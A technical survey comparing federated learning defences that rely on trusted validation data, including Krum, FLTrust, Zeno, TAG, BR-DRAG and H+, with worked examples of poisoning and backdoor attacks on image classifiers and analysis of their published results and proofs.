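# Trusted validation data for defending federated learning: client-held and public test sets compared

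## Why federated learning defences use trusted validation data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many holders, called clients, keep to themselves. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own machine and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new version of the global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed the method at Google for phones, whose messages and photographs are often too private to collect. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, list later uses: Google's phone keyboard, credit-risk prediction at the bank WeBank, and a joint search for drugs by more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

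Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot directly check whether an update came from honest training. Many defences therefore test updates, or the models built from them, on trusted validation data, which are held-out examples that the defender assumes have not been tampered with. A server could instead compare the updates with one another, but this method has limits, especially when the clients' data differ.

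Suppose ten hospitals train a model that classifies chest X-rays as pneumonia, tuberculosis or clear. Nine are general hospitals, and the tenth is a chest clinic that treats most of the region's tuberculosis.

### One round of training

At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to the hospitals. Hospital $k$ starts from $w_t$ and makes several passes over its own $n_k$ X-rays, each time adjusting the parameters to reduce the model's errors, until it reaches a local model $w_{t+1}^k$. It sends back the update $g_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The server then computes

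$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k ,$$

and the next round begins. This is federated averaging. A hospital with 20,000 X-rays counts twice as much as one with 10,000.

### Poisoning attacks

A malicious client can carry out a poisoning attack by corrupting its training data and then training normally, or by writing a harmful update directly. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) defines the main types of attack by what the attacker tries to maximise or minimise. An untargeted attack lowers the probability that the model answers correctly on an ordinary input. A targeted attack raises the error rate on a chosen subset of inputs and leaves accuracy elsewhere high; in the hospital federation, an attacker might teach the model to label tuberculosis "clear". A backdoor is a targeted attack that uses a trigger, a pattern the attacker can add to any input.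 For example, the attacker might want the model to answer "clear" whenever a small white square appears in the corner of the film and to behave normally otherwise. The attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs for which the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

Backdoors are hard to detect by measuring accuracy, because a backdoored model performs normally on films without the trigger square. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that the malicious updates also look and largely behave like honest ones.

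Plain averaging offers no protection against any of these attacks. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one malicious client can make a weighted sum of updates equal any vector $U$, whatever the fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$. If the malicious client is the $n$th, it sends

$$g_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i g_i\Big),$$

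and everything except $U$ cancels. Take a single parameter and ten hospitals of equal size. Nine honest hospitals each send $+1$, and the attacker wants the average to be $-5$. It sends $-59$, because $(9 - 59)/10 = -5$. The proof lets the attacker know the other updates. Without that knowledge it cannot hit an exact target, but a large enough update still swamps the average.

### Comparing updates with each other

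Early defences relied on malicious updates being easy to spot, like an update of $-59$ among nine updates of $+1$. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which scores each update by its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server expects, and adopts the single update with the lowest score. Krum counts only the nearest neighbours because two colluding hospitals could defeat a server that picked the update nearest to all the others. One would send a remote vector that drags the centre of all the updates away, and the other would send that centre. Krum's guarantee needs $2f + 2 < n$, so with ten hospitals it can tolerate up to three attackers. Other rules replace the average with a median, taken either parameter by parameter (the coordinate-wise median) or as the point with the least total distance to all updates (the geometric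 median).

All these rules rely on honest updates resembling one another. In practice, clients hold data from different distributions, which McMahan and colleagues treated as a defining property of federated learning from the start. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example of the resulting failure. If an odd number of clients hold $+1$ or $-1$, split as evenly as possible, the true average is close to 0, but Krum and both medians return $+1$ or $-1$ even without an attacker.

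They then trained models on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, split unevenly among the clients. In one experiment, 20 honest clients trained on data in which each successive digit was rarer than the last. In another, 5 of 25 clients ran a "mimic" attack, in which every malicious client copies the same honest client's update, giving that client's data too much weight.

| Combination rule | Accuracy, no attackers | Accuracy, mimic attack |
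|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 89.90% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median | 82.60% | 78.93% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 91.53% |

With identically distributed data, every rule in the table scored above 97% without attackers and above 90% under the mimic attack. On uneven data, Krum and the medians did worse than no defence. Their scores without attackers are about what a model would get by learning only the two or three most common digits. In the hospital federation, the chest clinic's honest update lies far from the other nine, so Krum would not select it, the medians would stay close to the other updates, and the model would never learn to recognise tuberculosis. A mimicking hospital sends an update that is honest in content, and a test on validation data would accept it too.

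Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a fix called bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in random groups of $s$, and applies Krum or a median to the group averages, which usually differ less than individual updates do. However, one malicious update can spoil its whole group, so the share of malicious groups can be up to $s$ times the share of malicious updates. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that an unlucky shuffle may not reduce the differences at all, so bucketing gives no worst-case guarantee.

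No cleverer rule can escape the problem entirely. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measured client differences with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. Write $\nabla L_i$ for the gradient of honest client $i$, which gives the direction and strength with which its own data would change the model, and $\nabla L_H$ for the average over the set $H$ of honest clients. The assumption is that

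$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla L_i - \nabla L_H \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla L_H \rVert^2 .$$

Under this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless the malicious share satisfies $f/n < 1/(2+B^2)$. This limit is the usual one half when $B = 0$ and falls to one quarter when $B^2 = 2$. Even below the limit, there is a minimum error proportional to $G^2 f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$. For ten hospitals and $B^2 = 2$, this minimum is six times larger with two attackers than with one.

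The proof constructs two situations in which the server receives identical messages. Two hospitals hold data that favour one model, two hold data that strongly favour another, and the other six hold data that favour the second model so weakly that they hardly affect the outcome. The first pair is malicious in one situation, and the second pair is malicious in the other. The server must return one model for both situations, and that model is wrong in at least one of them.

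This is a worst case, and some methods work well in milder ones. Centred clipping, the last row of the table, keeps every update but caps its distance from a running estimate of the average, so the chest clinic still contributes. *GShield* (2025) groups updates by direction, learns a statistical profile of honest behaviour, and claims to need neither clean data nor assumptions about how client data are distributed. Its results may hold for the attacks tested, but Allouah and colleagues' bound applies to any algorithm that uses only client messages. Non-identical data therefore reduce the number of attackers a server can tolerate when it only compares updates with one another, but this does not prove that every server needs trusted examples. The stronger argument for trusted examples concerns attacks in which most clients are malicious.

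### What a small verified sample adds

If five of the ten hospitals collude, they can attack without sending unusual values. Each relabels its tuberculosis films as "clear" and then trains carefully, so the server receives two groups of five updates, each internally consistent. The server would receive the same updates if the two groups swapped roles, so the updates alone can't show which group is honest. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes the general case, in which half the data are fake but may follow the same distribution as the real data except for a large shift, and nothing in the data identifies the real half. A larger malicious share can produce more false groups. If only three hospitals are honest, the other seven can form two false groups of three, with one hospital left over.

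Charikar and colleagues drew two conclusions from this symmetry. The first is that if a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is real, an algorithm can often still produce a short list of roughly $1/\alpha$ candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning, and it works because fake data that resemble the real data can bias the answer only slightly, while fake data that differ a lot form a separate cluster. The second is that choosing from the list takes outside information, which their "semi-verified" model supplies as a few examples guaranteed to come from the real distribution. Choosing among $m$ candidates takes on the order of $\log m$ verified examples. Each example can rule out a wrong candidate, so the probability that one survives falls exponentially with the number of examples, and doubling the list adds only a fixed number of examples.

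A handful of correctly labelled tuberculosis films is therefore enough to identify which group of five hospitals is honest, though too few to train a good model. Most of the information still comes from the untrusted updates.

Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, applied the idea to training by treating each client's gradient as one data point. Simpler defences compute a reference gradient from the trusted examples and discard client gradients that are too far from it. Zhao and Wan calculate that the error of such defences scales as $\sqrt{d/N_A}$, with $d$ parameters and $N_A$ trusted examples, which is little better than training on the trusted examples alone. Their own method uses the trusted data only along directions in which the client gradients disagree strongly, and relies on the client gradients in all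 other directions.

These guarantees rest on assumptions that real validation data may not meet. The verified examples must come from the same distribution as the honest data. Zhao and Wan show why they must also be unknown to the attacker. Suppose the honest value of a parameter is 1.0, but the trusted sample is small and puts it at 0.8. An attacker who knows the sample can place its own updates at 0.6. The honest and malicious updates are then equally far from the trusted estimate, so the sample cannot separate them. The error bounds also grow with the spread of the honest data, so hospitals with very different patients get weaker guarantees even from a perfect sample.

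### Phones and institutions

The strength of the majority argument depends on who the clients are. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cross-device from cross-silo federations. Cross-device federations have thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, of which a tiny fraction joins each round. Cross-silo federations have up to about 100 institutions, such as banks and hospitals, and all of them usually join every round. In a federation of phones, an attacker can register fake clients, which is the threat that Kabir and colleagues assume.

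Coordinated attacks seem much less likely when the clients are hospitals. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) argues that direct tampering with updates is impractical between institutions, since contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. It also reports that data poisoning had no effect in its cross-silo experiments, even under plain averaging. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) likewise treats poisoning as a smaller concern in this setting. The claim about tampering is a judgement about incentives, however, and bad updates can also arise without malice. Blanchard and colleagues include stalled processes and biased sampling among the faults a server must survive. One faulty hospital in ten also contributes a tenth of the average, far more than one phone in a thousand. The better reason for using trusted validation data with hospitals is therefore that a faulty hospital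 is difficult to tell from an unusual one.

### Where validation data can come from

| Source | In the hospital federation | Who can see the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Samples the server labels itself | The server's operator pays radiologists to label a few hundred films | The operator |
| Public dataset | The operator downloads a published X-ray archive | Everyone, including attackers |
| Samples clients hand over | Each hospital sends the server 50 films | The operator |
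| Data that stay with clients | Hospitals test models on their own films and report scores | The hospital that holds them |
| Synthetic data | A generative model produces artificial films | Whoever runs the generator |

A root dataset is a small trusted dataset that the server holds and uses to compute its own reference update, as in FLTrust. Validators are clients that test models on their own data.

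Each source can violate a different assumption of the theory. The operator can keep its own labelled films secret, but the patients in them may not match the task. A public archive has the same weakness, and the attacker can access it too. The hospitals' own films match the task by construction, but the attacker controls some of the hospitals and can submit mislabelled films or report false scores. Synthetic films are only as representative as the data used to build the generator.

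### The privacy cost

Many federations hide individual updates from the server because an update can reveal a client's data. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a model that predicts the next word a user will type. Some of its parameters change only if the user typed a particular word, so a single update can expose the list of words typed. The paper's remedy, secure aggregation, shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel in the sum.

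Suppose three hospitals hold the values 5, 7 and 11 and do all arithmetic modulo 100. Each pair shares a number, which is 30 for the first and second, 45 for the first and third, and 12 for the second and third. The first hospital sends $5+30+45 = 80$. The second sends $7-30+12$, which is 89 modulo 100, and the third sends $11-45-12$, which is 54 modulo 100. Each message looks random by itself, but the three add up to 223, which is 23 modulo 100, the correct sum. The full protocol also recovers the sum when some clients drop out.

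Secure aggregation also hides attackers. In the earlier example, the server would receive only the ten hospitals' total of $-50$ and could not tell that one of them had sent $-59$. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between privacy and robustness, because a server that can inspect an update can also try to reconstruct the data behind it.

The privacy loss from validation is whatever the server, another client or an outsider can learn about a client's data that they could not learn in the same federation without the check. This includes films that a hospital hands over and scores that reveal something about its patients. It also includes what another hospital can learn when it receives the hospital's model for testing, because gradient inversion can rebuild training examples from an update. Testing on a public archive exposes no client's films, but it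 still causes privacy loss if the server has to switch off secure aggregation to test each update.

### The accuracy cost

The accuracy cost is the accuracy lost because the validation data differ from the clients' data. Let $V$ be the validation set in use and $V^*$ a set of the same size drawn from the honest clients' pooled data. Let $a_0(V)$ be the accuracy on the clients' data of a model trained with the defence and no attack, and $a_1(V)$ the accuracy under a given attack. Then

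$$\text{loss without an attack} = a_0(V^*) - a_0(V), \qquad \text{loss under attack} = a_1(V^*) - a_1(V).$$

Published experiments usually don't isolate how much accuracy a defence loses because of its validation data. Cao and colleagues, for instance, want a defence to be efficient, to preserve accuracy when there is no attack (fidelity) and to preserve it under attack (robustness). In both cases they compare the defence's accuracy with that of plain averaging without attackers, so the gap includes losses from every other flaw in the defence. Isolating the loss due to validation data requires an experiment that changes that data and holds everything else fixed.

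Validation data from outside the federation are likely to differ somewhat from the clients' data, because federated learning is meant for tasks where outside data fall short. McMahan and colleagues recommended it when training on the clients' data has a clear advantage over training on available substitutes, and noted that people write differently in chats than on Wikipedia.

Suppose the public X-ray archive contains almost no tuberculosis. The chest clinic's update improves the model on tuberculosis but leaves its archive score unchanged or slightly lower, so the server discards a good update. A malicious hospital that trains the model to label tuberculosis "clear" also leaves the archive score unchanged, and the server accepts its update. Overall accuracy can hide both errors. If tuberculosis accounts for 4% of the hospitals' films, missing every case lowers overall accuracy by at most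 four percentage points, so the measurement has to include accuracy for each disease and, for targeted attacks and backdoors, the attack success rate.

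## How a server tests updates on its own data

A server that holds trusted examples can measure how each update changes the model's loss or accuracy on them. It can also train on the examples and compare its own update with each client's. Both methods require the server to read each update separately, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

### Measuring the effect on loss or accuracy

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) proposed two rules that test an update by leaving it out. For each client, the server builds one version of the next global model with the client's update and one without it, and runs both on held-out data. Error-rate-based rejection compares the share of examples that the two versions get wrong. Loss-based rejection compares their cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability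 the model gives to the correct answer. The server discards the $m$ updates that raise the error rate or loss the most, where $m$ is the number of malicious clients it expects, and combines the rest.

Loss is a more sensitive measure than error rate. If an update lowers the model's probability of "tuberculosis" on a tuberculosis film from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer is still correct and the error rate doesn't change, but the loss on that film rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

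A small example shows how these rules can fail. Suppose a model has two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both currently 0, and its loss on the server's films is

$$F(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 5)^2 .$$

The server can learn nothing about $w_2$ from the films, as could happen if $w_2$ mattered only for a disease they don't show. Two honest hospitals send $(3,4)$ and $(1,0)$. One attacker sends $(-10,0)$ to reverse the training. Another sends $(8,-6)$, which improves $w_1$ and pushes $w_2$ the wrong way.

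| Update | Sender | Change in loss when the average includes it | Loss reduction on its own | Loss reduction minus $0.1\lVert g\rVert^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,4)$ | honest | −4.10 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| $(1,0)$ | honest | −0.76 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| $(-10,0)$ | malicious | +9.63 | −100 | −110 |
| $(8,-6)$ | malicious | −14.38 | 8.0 | −2.0 |

With $m = 2$ and plain averaging, loss-based rejection removes $(-10,0)$ and then the honest $(1,0)$, because the second attacker's $(8,-6)$ does more to offset the first attacker's update. The two remaining updates average to $(5.5,-1)$, while the two honest updates average to $(2,2)$. The poisoned result even has the lower held-out loss, at 0.125 against 4.5. Cao and colleagues, three of whom had helped develop the rejection rules, later described this use of held-out data as ineffective in many cases.

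Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, score each update by itself and subtract a penalty for its size. Written for updates rather than gradients, the score is

$$\text{score}(g) = F(w) - F(w + g) - \rho \lVert g \rVert^2 ,$$

where the server estimates $F$ on a small batch of held-out examples and chooses the constant $\rho$. It averages the highest-scoring updates and drops as many as it expects to be malicious. The last two columns of the table show the score with $\rho = 0$ and $\rho = 0.1$. Without the penalty, the server keeps $(3,4)$ and $(8,-6)$. With it, the server keeps the two honest updates, because a large change in $w_2$ now counts against an update even though the films can't detect it.

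The penalty limits how far an attacker can push in one round, but it doesn't reveal the direction of the push. If the second attacker halves its update to $(4,-3)$, the loss reduction of 12 minus the penalty of 2.5 gives a score of 9.5, which is the highest. The server then averages $(4,-3)$ with $(3,4)$ and drops the honest $(1,0)$.

### FLTrust

With FLTrust, the server does not have to guess how many clients are malicious, and it usually reduces an update's weight instead of rejecting it. Each round has five steps.

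1. The server trains the current global model on its root dataset, with the same number of steps as a client, and obtains a reference update $g_0$.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and the reference, $c_i = \langle g_i, g_0\rangle / (\lVert g_i\rVert \lVert g_0\rVert)$. This is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.
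3. It sets negative similarities to zero. The result, $T_i = \max(0, c_i)$, is the client's trust score.
4. It rescales every client's update to the length of the reference, $\bar g_i = \frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\, g_i$.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and moves the global model by a multiple $\alpha$ of the result:

$$g = \frac{\sum_i T_i\, \bar g_i}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha g .$$

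In the example, one training step on $F$ with a learning rate of 0.2 gives the reference $(1,0)$.

| Update | Sender | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,4)$ | honest | 0.6 | 0.6 | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 25% |
| $(1,0)$ | honest | 1 | 1 | $(1, 0)$ | 42% |
| $(-10,0)$ | malicious | −1 | 0 | $(-1, 0)$ | 0% |
| $(8,-6)$ | malicious | 0.8 | 0.8 | $(0.8, -0.6)$ | 33% |

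The weighted sum is $(0.36, 0.48) + (1, 0) + (0.64, -0.48) = (2, 0)$. Dividing by the total trust of 2.4 gives a combined update of about $(0.83, 0)$. The attacker that tried to reverse training has no influence. The other attacker has a third of the total weight, more than the honest hospital that sent $(3,4)$.

Without any attackers, the same rule would have given $(0.85, 0.30)$. The attack therefore hardly affects $w_1$, which the root data measure, but cancels all the progress on $w_2$, which they don't measure. Shrinking the malicious update would make no difference, because every update ends up the same length.

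An attacker faces a trade-off between an update's trust score and how far it points sideways. An update at an angle $\theta$ to the reference gets a trust score of $\cos\theta$, and a share $\sin\theta$ of its length points sideways. Its sideways push before the final division is the product, $\cos\theta\sin\theta = \tfrac12\sin 2\theta$, which peaks at 0.5 when the angle is 45°. The update $(8,-6)$ lies at about 37° and reaches 0.48. The same formula applies to honest clients with unusual data, and the server ignores an honest update completely if it lies more than 90° from the reference.

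Cao and colleagues checked the design by removing one part at a time in an experiment on handwritten digits. When they kept negative similarities, the model misclassified 28% of test images without an attack and about 90% under most attacks. Without rescaling, an attack that multiplies malicious updates by the number of clients raised the error to 94%. When they added the server's own update to the average with a trust score of 1, an attack tailored to FLTrust raised the error from 7% to 94%. Rescaling only the long updates worked almost as well as the full method, with errors of 6% throughout, so enlarging short updates contributes little.

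### The 2021 results

In their main experiments, published at a security conference in 2021, Cao and colleagues used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a root dataset of 100 examples. MNIST-0.5 divides the MNIST digit images so that half the images of each digit go to one group of ten clients and the rest are spread over the other groups. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, in the same way.

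| | MNIST-0.5 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, error without an attack | 4% | 16% |
| FLTrust, error without an attack | 5% | 18% |
| Plain averaging, error under the worst untargeted attack | 28% | 90% |
| Coordinate-wise median, error under the worst untargeted attack | 90% | 82% |
| FLTrust, error under the worst untargeted attack | 6% | 20% |
| Plain averaging, backdoor success rate | 100% | 100% |
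| FLTrust, backdoor success rate | 0% | 2% |

A model trained only on the 100 digits in the root dataset had an error of 21%. When the server instead used those digits as a reference for judging clients, the error was 5% or 6%. This result fits the theory of semi-verified learning. Increasing the root dataset from 100 to 500 digits reduced the error only slightly further.

In both columns, an adaptive attack and an older one tied as the most damaging untargeted attacks on FLTrust. The adaptive attacker knows every honest update, the aggregation rule and the reference. It makes small random changes to each malicious update and follows the directions that increase the damage, aiming to push the global model as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise take. FLTrust withstood this attack with roughly 40% to 60% of clients malicious, depending on the dataset.

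The search covers only attacks that do untargeted damage in a single round, and it might miss the strongest of these. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. They also warn that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root dataset, and suggest that a company have its own employees produce the examples in it.

These conditions favour the root dataset, because Cao and colleagues drew its examples at random from the clients' pooled training data and then removed them from the clients' sets. In the notation of the accuracy cost, $V$ was a sample of the kind called $V^*$, so the two-point loss on CIFAR-10 without an attack comes from the defence itself or the small size of the sample. In their separate experiment with a skewed root dataset, results worsened as the skew grew.

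### What the convergence theorem establishes

Cao and colleagues also give a theorem which they state for any number of malicious clients. Let $w^*$ be the best possible model and $w^t$ the model after $t$ rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert w^t - w^* \rVert \le (1-\rho)^t\, \lVert w^0 - w^* \rVert + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is now a rate of progress rather than Zeno's penalty. If $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, the first term shrinks each round and the model settles within a fixed distance of the best one. That distance depends on the number of parameters $d$ and the size of the root dataset $|D_0|$:

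$$\Delta_1 = \sigma_1\sqrt{\frac{2}{|D_0|}}\,\sqrt{d\ln 6 + \ln(3/\delta)} ,$$

where $\sigma_1$ describes how much the gradient varies from one example to another. Quadrupling the root dataset halves $\Delta_1$. For a network with a million parameters and 100 root examples, $\Delta_1$ is about 190 times $\sigma_1$, which is far too large to explain the good results in the experiments.

The theorem assumes that the expected loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere, but the loss of a neural network does not. It also assumes that the root dataset and every client's dataset are independent samples from one distribution. The proof needs this second assumption to show that the gradient on the root data is close to the true gradient. If the root films come from different kinds of patients than the clients' films, the gradient on them leads towards the best model for the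 root patients, and collecting more such films only makes the estimate of this wrong gradient more precise. The MNIST-0.5 and CIFAR-10 experiments violate the assumption because their clients hold different mixtures of classes.

There is a more basic problem with the proof. It defines

$$1 - \rho = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L ,$$

where $\mu$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss and $\Delta_2$ is another sampling error. It then sets the learning rate to $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, which makes the last term $\mu/L$. If $\mu/L$ is 0.5, the square root is 0.97 and the sum is at least 1.47. The sum exceeds 1 for every possible value of $\mu/L$, so the first term of the bound grows each round, and the condition for convergence never holds.

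The claim that the guarantee holds for any number of attackers is false, so a different proof could not establish it. Suppose the loss is a perfectly round bowl with $\mu = L = 1$, the root data give the exact gradient, and every client is malicious. Each client sends an update almost perpendicular to the reference, with a cosine of 0.01. The trust scores are tiny, but the server divides by their sum, so the attackers together still have all the weight. With the proof's learning rate of 0.5, the model moves about 11% farther from the minimum each round. Low trust scores limit attackers' influence only when honest clients score higher. The evidence that FLTrust withstands a malicious majority is therefore experimental.

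### Comparing model outputs

The backdoor attackers in the 2021 experiments scaled up their malicious updates, which FLTrust's rescaling undoes. Lavond, Cheng and Li (2024), in *Trusted Aggregation (TAG)*, tested subtler backdoors. One, Neurotoxin, places the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. Another divides the trigger among several attackers. FLTrust delayed these attacks in some settings but did not prevent them, and the coordinate-wise median also failed. Lavond and colleagues explain that a backdoor attacker trains mostly on the ordinary task and gives the backdoor only a small weight, so its update can point in nearly the same direction as an honest one.

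TAG compares models' outputs on clean examples rather than their parameters. The server trains its own trusted model from the current global model. It then runs the global model, the trusted model and each client's model on the clean examples and records the raw score each gives to each class. For each class, it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to measure how far a model's scores have shifted from the global model's. A model's overall shift is its largest shift in any class. The server excludes a client if the overall shift of the client's model exceeds a fixed multiple of the trusted model's.

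Suppose the trusted X-ray model shifts by 0.05 for pneumonia, 0.10 for tuberculosis and 0.20 for clear, and the multiple is 2. The limit is then 2 × 0.20 = 0.40. A malicious hospital trains its model to label any film with a white square "clear". This may shift the scores for "clear" by 0.55 even on films without the square, in which case the server drops the hospital's update because the shift exceeds the limit.

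The multiple is needed because one trusted model will usually shift less than the most unusual honest client. If honest shifts in each class were uniformly distributed, a client's largest shift would average between half the true maximum and the maximum itself, so a multiple between 1 and 2 would be about right. Lavond and colleagues acknowledge that real shifts may not follow this pattern. They used 2 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, and 1.1 for STL10, a third image dataset. They also smooth the limit over several rounds, because otherwise an attacker could get through in a round when the trusted model happened to shift a lot.

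In tests by Lavond and colleagues, the same attackers took part in every round from the start. TAG blocked the backdoors with up to 40% of the updates malicious, without much loss of ordinary accuracy. The clients in the main tests had nearly equal shares of each class, which makes the shift from an honest update easy to predict, but the researchers also report stable results in further tests with uneven data. TAG can still miss an attack in which a model with very different parameters produces similar outputs on the clean examples, so they suggest combining it with other checks.

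### Bending updates towards the reference

Later designs keep FLTrust's root dataset and change how the server uses the reference. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, argue that a trust score can suppress an honest client whose data are merely unusual. Their method, BR-DRAG, gives every client equal weight but bends its update towards the reference:

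$$v_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,\bar g_i + \lambda_i\, g_0, \qquad \lambda_i = \kappa\,(1 - c_i).$$

As in FLTrust, $\bar g_i$ is the rescaled update and $c_i$ is its cosine similarity to the reference. The constant $\kappa$, set to 0.5 in the experiments, controls how strongly the server adjusts the updates.

In the four-update example, the honest $(3,4)$ becomes $(0.68, 0.64)$ and the honest $(1,0)$ is unchanged. The malicious $(8,-6)$ becomes $(0.82, -0.54)$. The malicious $(-10,0)$ points in exactly the opposite direction from the reference, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the server replaces it with the reference. The average is about $(0.88, 0.03)$, close to FLTrust's $(0.83, 0)$, and the attack on $w_2$ succeeds almost as well as before.

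BR-DRAG gets much of its resistance from this replacement. If most clients send reversed updates, the average consists mostly of copies of the server's own update, and training is close to training on the root dataset alone, so the size of that dataset matters. Xiao and colleagues use 3,000 examples by default and describe this as typical of earlier work, but FLTrust's default was 100. They compare BR-DRAG with plain averaging, FLTrust and two methods based on the geometric median, but not with a model trained on the 3,000 examples alone. BR-DRAG still converged when 60% of clients were malicious, but without that comparison it is hard to tell how much the clients contributed.

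When 30% of clients were malicious and reversed their updates, BR-DRAG was 13.4% and 9.8% more accurate than FLTrust on CIFAR-10 at two levels of difference between clients. These margins should be interpreted cautiously because the rule tested as FLTrust differs from the one Cao and colleagues defined. The tested rule gives each client's update the reference's direction but keeps the update's original length, so it discards what honest clients learned in other directions and doesn't limit long updates. A second comparison keeps each client's direction and rescales its length, but doesn't divide by the total trust. In the four-update example, this would shorten the step from 0.83 to 0.5. Slower training could therefore account for some of the gap.

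Xiao and colleagues also varied the root dataset. Accuracy fell when they made it smaller, corrupted up to 10% of it, or removed three classes, but BR-DRAG still outperformed their version of FLTrust in the comparisons they report.

The convergence theorem assumes that honest updates, taken together, point in broadly the same direction as the reference. It doesn't require strongly convex loss or identically distributed clients, and it puts no fixed limit on the share of attackers. One version sets $\kappa$ from the number of attackers and the angles of their updates, which a server can't know. The published algorithm also has a weakness that would be easy to fix. At the start of the round, the server sends the reference to all selected clients, although honest clients never use it, so attackers can tailor their updates to it.

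### Checking random pieces of an update

Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *H+*, start from a different objection to FLTrust. In a model with millions of parameters, cosine similarities tend to be close to zero even for honest updates, and computing them over every parameter takes time. H+ picks a random set of $r$ parameters and compares the client's values $y_j$ with the reference values $x_j$ on that set:

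$$H = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{|x_j|}{|y_j - x_j| + |x_j|} .$$

An update that exactly matches the reference scores 1. If the reference is $(1,2)$, the update $(2,2)$ scores $(0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75$ and the reversed update $(-1,-2)$ scores one third. An update of all zeros scores one half, more than the reversed one, so a server using the score alone would tolerate clients that contribute nothing. H+ therefore subtracts a penalty that grows when an update is very large or very small.

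In H+, the server keeps the $N$ highest-scoring clients, repeats the check on new random sets of parameters, and averages only the updates from clients that pass every time. An attacker can't know in advance which parameters the server will examine. The checks add little computation as long as they cover far fewer parameters in total than the model has. Without trusted data, the server can use the output of Krum or a median as the reference, but then H+ fails whenever that rule fails.

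Unlike FLTrust, H+ needs an estimate of the number of attackers in order to choose $N$. In the main experiments, Zuo and colleagues set $N$ to the true number of honest clients. They also tried values somewhat above and below it, and H+ still beat the other methods, though it usually did worse when $N$ was too low.

The H+ tests used 50 clients, of which between 50% and 90% were attackers. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, H+ reached 53% accuracy when 50% of clients sent random noise and 42% when 90% did. FLTrust reached 32% and 30%, and Zeno++, a later version of Zeno that adds a cosine comparison, reached 39% and 33%. On CIFAR-10 with 80% of clients sending noise, Zeno++ was more accurate than H+, at 57% to 53%.

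Each of these figures is the highest test accuracy a method reached in any training round. An operator without a labelled test set could not identify that round, and a later collapse in accuracy would not show in the figure. The runs also lasted only 100 rounds, whereas Cao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 1,500, so FLTrust's low scores don't contradict the 2021 results. Neither Zuo and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues report a backdoor test, and their gains over FLTrust are against attacks that lower overall accuracy.

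## How mismatched public data lowers accuracy

In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues gave the server examples from the same pool as the clients' data. An operator who downloads a public archive can't be sure that it matches the clients' data, and having a third party hold the data doesn't guarantee a match either. *FL-OA* (2026) points out that in FL-Auditor, an earlier design in which a third party keeps the root dataset, the dataset's distribution still differs in practice from that of the data on clients' devices.

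### Sampling noise and distribution mismatch

A validation set can mislead the server because it is small or because it comes from the wrong distribution. Suppose a model correctly classifies 85% of the hospitals' films but 90% of films like those in the archive. If the server tests it on 100 archive films, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/100}$, or 3 percentage points. With 10,000 films, the standard error falls to 0.3 points and the server can be confident that the accuracy on such films is close to 90%, but that is still five points higher than the accuracy on the hospitals' films.

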